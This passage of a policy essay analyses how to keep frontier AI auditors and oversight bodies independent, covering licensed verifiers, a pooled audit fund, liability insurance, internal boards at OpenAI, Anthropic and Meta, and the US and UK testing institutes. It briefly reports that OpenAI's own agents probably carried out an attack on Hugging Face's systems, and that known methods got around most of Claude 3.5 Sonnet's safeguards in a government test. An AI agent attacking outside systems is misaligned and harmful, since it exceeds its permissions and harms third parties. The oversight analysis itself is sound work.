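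The paper proposes a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to police the auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This would raise both d and L. The paper is less definite about who should pay for audits, calling only for urgent exploration of alternatives to payment by the developer.

Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate models, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. These organisations would gain business if governments followed the advice. But they would also have to disclose more and would lose some freedom to move staff to developers, so the proposals are not simply self-serving.

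Evaluators have started to set rules without waiting for a law. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR and Transluce, has published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. A developer that wants control over publication can get around one evaluator's refusal by hiring another, but if every serious evaluator refuses, it gains nothing by switching, so q falls in the model. The standard cannot bind an evaluator that has not adopted it.

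Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million received through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, in 2024. Irregular, which tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, sells its services to developers and announced $80 million from investors in 2025. One of the lead investors was Sequoia Capital, which has also invested in OpenAI. Disclosure rules should cover an auditor's owners as well as its payments from developers, or they would miss links like this one.

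### Licensed verifiers that compete

Reformers have proposed several ways to make auditors less dependent on the developers they check. The best known lets developers choose their auditor, but only from those with a government licence. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this a regulatory market. The government sets safety outcomes and licenses private regulators, and every developer must buy oversight from one of them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes how the idea has spread. Dean Ball developed a related version that he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

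Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. Private verifiers could update their methods every few months and would compete to find better ones, which is an advantage because last year's best test may be useless now.

Private auditors may also compete on leniency. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of a third large rating agency, Fitch. Where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Manuel Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

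Hadfield answers that the government would supervise the verifiers and take away the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud or leaks of personal data, because officials could compare the records of different verifiers' clients. It is much less promising for catastrophes, which are too rare to show which verifiers are lax. The government would need to have audits re-checked, or plant flaws to see whether verifiers find them. The country also has only about five large clients, so losing one would be serious for any verifier.

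### A pooled fund that assigns the auditor

Koivula and Tlaie would instead take the choice of assessor away from the developer. Companies would pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Of the available ideas, this is closest to the rules that worked in Gujarat.

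Koivula and Tlaie suggest a contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for a top company in 2025. At the same rate, the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026 would bring in about $360 million, although not all of that spending would count. Capital spending is an awkward basis for the charge because OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power. A compulsory levy with a fixed total, divided among companies by revenue, would work better.

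A small market makes random assignment harder than it was in Gujarat. Perhaps only four organisations can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one of them may recently have advised the developer. Random assignment could still work with four. Each would have a one-in-four chance of being assigned a particular developer next year, whatever it reported this year, so q would be zero.

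Developers may have good reasons to object to some auditors, such as security concerns, but an unlimited right to object would again give auditors a reason to be lenient. Suppose a developer may reject one of the four auditors each year without giving a reason, and always rejects the harshest. That auditor then has no chance of the next assignment, while each of the others has a one-in-three chance. With F at $8 million, honesty costs an auditor about $2.7 million, more than the $2 million that shading costs when there are no re-checks. The developer should therefore have to give a reason for its objection, and the fund should be free to overrule it.

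Developers could then try to influence the fund. If they dominate its board, they can agree on a list of undemanding auditors, and choosing at random from that list would not help. It would be better for a public agency to control the list. The agency would also need to reserve some work for new auditors, since four auditors that share all the business have little reason to improve.

### Compulsory insurance

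AI Frontiers favors replacing the auditor's incentive by requiring developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would assess the risk because they would pay for mistakes with their own capital. An insurer that understated the risk to please a developer would charge too little and lose money when claims came in.

This has worked for other machines. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into TÜV, the German system of safety inspection. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and no single explosion could bankrupt them all.

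Frontier AI may meet neither condition. Nobody has loss records for a catastrophe that has not happened, and one flaw in a popular model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once. The limit on cover is a deeper problem. In the earlier example, a release has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. If the policy pays at most $10 billion, the public's expected loss is $50 billion, while the insurer's is $100 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the public $25 billion on average but the insurer only $50 million, so the insurer would not insist on it if it cost the developer much more than that.

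American law has capped the liability of nuclear plant operators since 1957. Operators must now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and share the cost of a larger accident up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about any damage beyond that. The insurers inspect plants, but they are not treated as a substitute for the nuclear regulator.

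Having capital at risk does not guarantee good judgement about rare events either. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold guarantees on mortgage securities for modest fees. When many of those securities lost value together, the American government had to commit about $182 billion to keep the company from failing. The people who sold the guarantees had earned their bonuses in the years before the losses, much as the partners in Andersen's Houston office had profited from Enron before it collapsed.

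Insurance therefore looks most useful for harms up to a few billion dollars, where claims are frequent enough for insurers to learn from. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, which would at least show what cover exists. If lawmakers make insurance compulsory, they should not let a developer give the insurer a report from an auditor the developer chose. The insurer could instead get the report from an auditor assigned by the fund, and an oversight body could use the same report to judge the larger risks that no policy covers.

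## Oversight bodies inside the companies

An auditor's report has an effect only if someone with authority over the model acts on it. Under the White House accord, a committee of the developer's own directors would have that authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each set up some kind of internal overseer before the accord.

### What directors can do and whom they answer to

A board of directors has powers that outsiders get only through a law or a contract. It can demand documents, question employees, examine models that are unannounced or kept for internal research, cancel a launch immediately and dismiss the chief executive.

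Directors learn most of what they know about a company from its managers. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board in 2022, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

Directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts rarely question a decision that directors made honestly, on good information and without a conflict of interest. A board can therefore usually justify a delay by arguing that an accident would cost the company more. Directors feel pressure for speed mainly because, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and companies often pay them in shares.

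Shareholders sometimes use these rights to demand more safety. After the 737 MAX crashes, some sued Boeing's directors for neglecting aircraft safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let the case proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. But the suit concerned what the crashes had cost Boeing, not the 346 deaths, so the threat of such suits gives directors little reason to prevent harm that doesn't also hurt the company.

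OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must balance stockholders' returns against the interests of people their conduct affects and a public purpose named in their charter. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). This form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but seldom forces them to. Only stockholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balance, so being harmed by a model does not entitle someone to do so.

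### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many also owned equity in OpenAI, which investors valued at over $80 billion. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

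A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they lost trust in Altman, not because of product safety or the pace of development, so the episode was not clearly a defeat for safety. The directors also explained their decision badly to employees who might have supported them. A well-explained delay of one dangerous model might have gone better. Even so, the directors' legal power gave them little control once the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

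The blocking-threshold model can include the risk that others overturn a decision. Suppose a body pays its own cost of blocking, K, whatever happens next, and others then reverse its decision with probability r. As before, p is the chance of serious harm, H its size and B the benefit of releasing now. The body blocks when

(1 − r) × (p × H − B) > K

so its blocking threshold is

p > (B + K / (1 − r)) / H

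With invented values of H = 1,000, B = 20 and K = 10, the threshold is 3% if nobody can reverse the decision, 4% if the chance of reversal is 50%, and 12% if it is 90%. If K were zero, the threshold would stay at 2% whatever the chance of reversal, because the body would lose nothing by trying. K was large for OpenAI's directors, who risked their seats and the company itself.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

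Altman sat on the first version of this committee, which could only make recommendations. In September 2024 OpenAI re-formed it without him. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists four members: computer scientist Zico Kolter (chair), retired general Paul Nakasone, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and D'Angelo.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation to raise money more easily. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, accepted the change on conditions. Those conditions require decisions about safety and security to come before financial considerations, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board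 but not the corporation's, though he may attend all the corporation's board meetings and see its information on AI safety decisions.

Delaware's conditions go further than the ordinary duties of a public benefit corporation. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. The conditions also make the committee harder to weaken than one that exists only in a company's own bylaws, because weakening it would break OpenAI's commitment to public officials who could take it to court.

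The committee's power in practice is less clear. The Independent describes it as able to halt a release, while Kolter said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but it is unclear what part the committee played. Unless the committee publishes at least the number of releases it has delayed, outsiders cannot tell whether it is strict or inactive.

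Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021 and advises the US government, joined the committee in September 2026. A day after joining the nonprofit's board, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). His public criticism of the company is a good sign, but he is only one member. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee's secrecy makes it difficult to judge OpenAI this way.

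Before the restructuring, OpenAI said that its independent directors held no equity. An unlisted company does not have to publish its directors' shareholdings, so outsiders cannot easily check whether that is still true. Even if it is, the foundation itself received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake then worth some $130 billion. If a delay lowered the corporation's value by 2%, the foundation would have $2.6 billion less for its charitable work, a loss that even a committee member with no shares might regret.

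### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

While OpenAI was in turmoil, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed its trust, said that it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. If the general counsel was right, that is also a drawback for the public, because a trust with too little power to alarm investors may have too little power to stop managers.

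The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. According to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment, trustees serve one-year terms, and existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The short terms are a weakness because a trustee who annoys the others can be gone within a year. Christiano and Jason Matheny of RAND, the two original trustees best known for work on AI risk, both left within a year.

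The Trust's power comes from a special share that lets it elect and remove directors. It elected one of five directors in late 2023 and now elects four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic had promised the Trust a majority within four years and kept that promise. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or block a model's release. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to act, or replace them. That process is better suited to a slow disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over an imminent launch.

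A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a failsafe for an experiment that might go wrong. The required majority grew as the Trust gained power. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had not shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

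The documents for Anthropic's share offering show more clearly who those stockholders are. The seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the Trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Employees vote on certain matters through special shares, allocated almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. This allocation may favour employees who care about the mission, but they still work for the managers the Trust is supposed to check.

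The public cannot enforce the rules of Anthropic's Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an outside reading of the earlier charter, notes that the company and some long-standing stockholders can go to court to enforce them. Its author was told, but had not verified, that this was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause may have tested the Trust. The company has said it consults trustees on changes to its safety policy and sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. The trustees may have agreed that pausing alone was pointless, or they may have objected and lost. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) criticizes the Trust for operating in "near-total opacity", and there is no known case of the Trust stopping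 or delaying a model.

### What the share offerings change

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering and a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The new public shareholders cannot outvote the founders or choose most of the board. Anthropic also warns them in its filing that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests in the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This warning will make it hard for a shareholder who sues over a safety delay to claim they were not told of the risk.

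The founders, however, have a lot to lose. Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares and options, worth roughly $24 billion at the first day's closing price. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 2%, he would lose about $480 million on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but his loss on the remaining 20% would still be about $95 million. Most existing stockholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, so many employees have a personal interest in good news before then.

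Suppliers may restrain Anthropic more than shareholders do. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and owes $69.8 billion of that within 12 months. The proceeds of the offering and its existing cash total more than $230 billion, over three times what it owes in that first year. The offering therefore makes a short pause easier to afford, but in a long pause the company would still have to pay its suppliers, and neither its founders nor its trustees could cancel those obligations by a vote.

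Because the Trust controls most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq exempts the company from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

OpenAI does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Going public would force it to disclose its directors' shareholdings. Employees could also sell their shares more easily, which might give them a stronger interest in the timing of releases.

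### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, not its AI models. It is better protected than either of the bodies above. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members, and its trustees cannot remove a member because of a decision about content. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, according to a founding member's article in Just Security, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

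Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a post stays up. It must respond to the board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them. Yoshino and Lemos, who are board members, report that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that by the board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. That percentage is weak evidence of the board's independence, since Meta can adopt the recommendations that cost little to carry out and reject the expensive ones.

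In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April its Oversight Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its normal procedure, but the board had no power to reverse them. Board members can safely overrule Meta on a single post because one post is worth almost nothing to the company. If they could hold back a model worth billions, Meta would have much more reason to use its remaining influence, which is financial. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that funds the board, and it can decline to give more, though it cannot take back what it has given.

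| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Release of models | Four of seven board seats | Individual posts |
| Who could dissolve or weaken it | The foundation's board, within its commitments to two states | A supermajority of stockholders, probably the founders and employees together | Meta, by ending its contributions |
| How the company could starve it | By withholding staff or information | By withholding information | By letting the trust run out of money |
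| Equity | None for independent directors before 2025, but the foundation owns a large stake | None for trustees, though directors may hold shares | The trust pays members, not Meta |
| Known to have stopped or delayed a product | Undisclosed | No known case | No, only decisions on posts |

Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions. Their proposal resembles their own institution, but each feature would fix a specific weakness in the Trust or the committee. Combining these features with power over a release is the hard part, a power that no developer has yet given to people it cannot replace.

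### The committee promised in the White House accord

The accord asks each company to designate an "independent" committee of its board to oversee safety controls and ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors find. It does not define "independent", and the obvious fallback is the stock exchanges' definition. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company employed them in the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in a year for anything other than board service. Owning shares does not disqualify a director, so someone with $50 million of a developer's stock could sit on the committee as an independent member.

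The definition also does not cover who elects the director. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX, which owns xAI, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands when it listed in June. At each of these companies, even a director who has never worked there needs the founders' support to stay on the board.

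In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission made Facebook create an independent privacy committee of its board. A separate nominating committee had to choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them. The accord requires neither protection, and it does not mention a power to stop a release.

At least two of the six signatories had a suitable committee with named members by December 2026. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. Anthropic announced that the Trust, whose members hold no shares, appointed Narasimhan. Two members with other commitments could struggle to supervise a company that releases models every few weeks. OpenAI's committee already existed and belongs to the foundation, so it may not count as a committee of the company's board. Google, Meta,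 Nvidia and xAI have until 31 January 2027 to hold a first meeting. Microsoft and Amazon promised nothing. Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### Whether insiders see problems first

The best argument for internal bodies is that employees and directors can notice a danger months before an outsider gets access to the model. They know which tests the company skipped and which results surprised its researchers. A committee with authority could act on a warning the same day, while a regulator would first have to request information.

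Insiders do not always see a problem first, however. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A committee also depends on employees who are willing to speak. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. In a letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, they had asked the company to stop developing models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were connected to their concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*.

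OpenAI may be right about the confidential information, since a developer has to protect its secrets, and both sides' accounts are hard to check. But other employees will have noticed that three people who wrote to the committees no longer work at the company. A 2025 California law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to a private organisation.

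Critics of internal oversight argue that insiders answer to people who profit from a release. Managers control their careers, stockholders or founders elect most directors, and many employees own shares. Insiders' knowledge is still valuable, but these ties are a reason not to let them decide alone. A law could require a developer to send every safety report that reaches its board committee to the public oversight body on the same day, along with any member's written dissent. It could also let employees warn that body directly. The committee could still act first, but if it did nothing, the public body would have the same evidence and could step in.

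## Checking whether an existing body is independent

An assessor needs to look at both the legal texts that set up an oversight body and the body's conduct. The assessor can start with the texts, which are public and show what would protect the body if someone powerful turned against it. The body's conduct then shows whether it has used that protection or managed without it.

### Scoring the legal texts

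Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, published an index of regulators' formal independence in 2002 that other researchers still use. He adapted it from an index that Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti used for central banks. It has 21 questions in five groups: the head of the agency, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organisation, and its powers to regulate. Each answer scores from 0 to 1. On the question about the head's term, for example, five years scores 0.6 and more than eight years scores 1. The index is the average of the five group scores.

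Gilardi wanted to measure independence from politicians, so he gives a regulator the full mark for its source of funding if industry fees pay for it, and nothing if the government does. This scoring can be backwards for an AI body. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would get the full mark for its industry funding, which gives developers power over it. The shorter version below therefore has four questions about government, based on Gilardi's, and three new ones about developers.

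| Question | 1 point | ½ point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a term does the law give the head? | Five years or more | A shorter fixed term | None |
| Who can dismiss the head? | Nobody, except for causes unrelated to policy | The employer, under ordinary civil-service rules | A minister or president, at will |
| Who can overrule or withhold a finding? | Only a court | The government, if it publishes its reasons | The government, freely |
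| Who controls staff and budget? | The body | The body and the government together | The government |
| Can a developer cut the body's income? | No | Only when a fixed commitment ends | Yes |
| How does the body get access to models? | By legal right | By binding contract | By the developer's consent |
| May staff own shares in developers, or leave to work for them at once? | Neither | The rules restrict one or both | Both |

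The two subtotals should stay separate, because a single total would hide the difference when a body is well protected from government but badly protected from developers. Small differences in score mean little, because equal weights are only a convenience and nobody knows whether a long term of office matters as much as a secure budget. In 2012, Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tried to improve on equal weights with a statistical model that estimated the weights from many agencies' laws, but there are too few AI bodies to do the same for them.

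### How well legal protection predicts conduct

*De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compares the formal and actual independence of 16 Western European regulators, looking at their relations with both politicians and the companies they regulated. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. A regulator's age mattered, as did its membership of European networks of regulators and the number of politicians who would have to agree to change its powers.

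Hanretty and Koop were more optimistic in *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013). They judged actual independence by whether agency heads lost their jobs for political reasons, and found that heads with stronger legal protection were less likely to.

These results are compatible, because legal protection can make agencies more independent on average even if some are independent without it and others have it but are not independent. The two studies also measured different things. Legal protection is largely protection against dismissal, so it is not very surprising that it predicts who keeps a job. But an agency head can also keep a job for years by never annoying anyone, and would look independent in a study of dismissals.

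Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 senior appointments to Western European regulators and found that the more independent an agency was by law, the more likely governments were to appoint people with ties to a governing party. A government that can't control an official later has more reason to choose a loyal one at the start. An assessor who gives a body a high score for its legal protection should also find out who its first appointees were.

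Maggetti's finding about age is discouraging for AI, since every body discussed here was created in 2023 or later. A law can protect a new body, but it can't give it the reputation that helps make interference risky for politicians.

### What to look for in a body's conduct

Five kinds of evidence are usually available to outsiders.

- Findings against a major developer count most when the body publishes them itself, names the company, and could lose something by doing so. Criticism of a company that the government already dislikes shows much less.
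- Decisions reversed from above show who is really in charge. One reversal with published reasons is less worrying than a series of quiet ones.
- Silences matter most when they break a habit. If a body has published its tests for two years and then stops, the assessor should look for a reason, such as a new secrecy rule, and check whether it covers everything that has gone missing.
- Departures are informative when a head leaves early, soon after a disputed decision, or for a company the body tests. Ordinary staff turnover in AI is high because developers pay so well.
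- The dependency ratio, the share of income from the largest payer, should include free computing and other gifts. A tax-funded body will have a ratio near 100%, so the assessor also needs to know who the payer is and how fast the money could stop.

The table applies the procedure to three public bodies. The scores are rough judgements from public texts.

| | American centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
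|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from government (out of 4) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Protection from developers (out of 3) | 1½ | 1½ | 2½ |
| Largest payer | US government, nearly 100% | British government, nearly 100% | EU budget, nearly 100% |
| Findings against a major developer | Yes in 2024; known reports since June 2026 assess Chinese models | Yes, some without naming the model | None announced |
| Reversals from above | Director removed; reports paused | None known | None known |
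| Unexplained silences | Page on testing agreements removed | None known | Too early to tell |
| Departures | Three heads since February 2025 | Interim director appointed in 2025 | No forced departure known |

The American and British bodies score almost the same on paper, but their recent histories are very different. Laws therefore can't explain the difference, and the British institute would be almost as exposed as the American one if ministers changed their minds.

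### The American testing centre

The Biden administration created the centre as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and left in February 2025. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which publicly known methods got around most of the safeguards that the American institute tested. The centre has therefore published a critical finding about an American developer before, when it had no more legal protection than it has today.

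In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement. The centre became "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. In 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and mostly just replaced "AI" with "SI" in its description. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it now tests models under voluntary agreements and works to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It is awkward for an official who has just argued that foreign rules are excessive to publish evidence that they are needed.

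The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post within days. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His past employment was a conflict of interest, but keeping him away from tests of Anthropic's models would have dealt with most of it. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. If that is right, the centre's other staff learned that links to a developer the administration dislikes could end their careers there.

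His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department gave no reason, and NIST's director took over as acting head. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) mentions a report that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why the White House had "ousted" both men, though there is no public evidence that Fall was forced out. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer described in July as the centre's head of AI safety, joined OpenAI's safety committee in September. If he still advises the government, an assessor would want to know whether he helps test OpenAI's models.

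The halt in publication is less complete than some reports suggest. In June, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials had directed the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. But in July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST has also announced guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during training and testing.

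So the centre could still publish results about Chinese models and general advice. A report that Chinese models are behind suits both the American government and American developers, so it is weak evidence of independence from either. A new report criticising an American model would be stronger evidence. Khanna complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan asked it to study both.

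Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how well a model attacks networks could help attackers. Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results of its classified tests. But that risk doesn't explain why, in May, the department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Concern about secrecy extends beyond the president's opponents. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), sent by a Republican senator on 26 June, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research as far as possible.

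In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to a report by The Information, as summarised by Reuters and carried by CNA. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described an informal arrangement, citing two anonymous former officials. Critics fear that the White House will change or mute findings to please the industry.

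Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because accurate tests are not much use if nobody in power reads them. According to Transformer, the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's models a few days before the government forced them offline in June, but its results had little influence on the decision. The British institute's links to the prime minister's office seem to have helped it.

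However, the centre could have access to the president without being controlled by his staff. It could brief the White House every week and still publish its own conclusions. Under the reported arrangement, the officials who receive an unwelcome result could also decide what happens to it. Because the arrangement is informal, no document shows what they may change. It would be safer to write down the reporting line and give the centre's director the right to publish an unclassified summary of every test.

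Money is another limit. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026 by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The centre has to repay that loan, so it is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff.

A bill to put the centre into law passed the House science committee unanimously in June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, called $20 million too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.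 Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, since the main mission of the Commerce Department, which houses NIST, is economic growth.

A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre or rewriting its purpose in a press release. It would not guarantee the centre's funding, because Congress can authorise $20 million and then appropriate less. To raise the centre's score much, the law would also have to give the director a fixed term and protect the centre's right to publish.

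### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute has no founding statute, so a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also tries to attract AI investment. Comparisons in the Associated Press and Transformer suggest that its budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year. Transformer says the institute has more than three times as many staff as the American centre.

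In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, insisted that its work would not change. The institute did keep testing models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, so the renaming changed less than it seemed to. But ministers had shown that they could remove a subject from the institute's work with an announcement, as the American government did four months later.

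The department has expanded its commercial ties since its agreement with Anthropic, signing agreements with OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind that December. It now hopes for help with public services or research from three companies whose models the institute tests. These agreements may improve the institute's access, but they also give the department more to lose if a developer takes offence at a finding.

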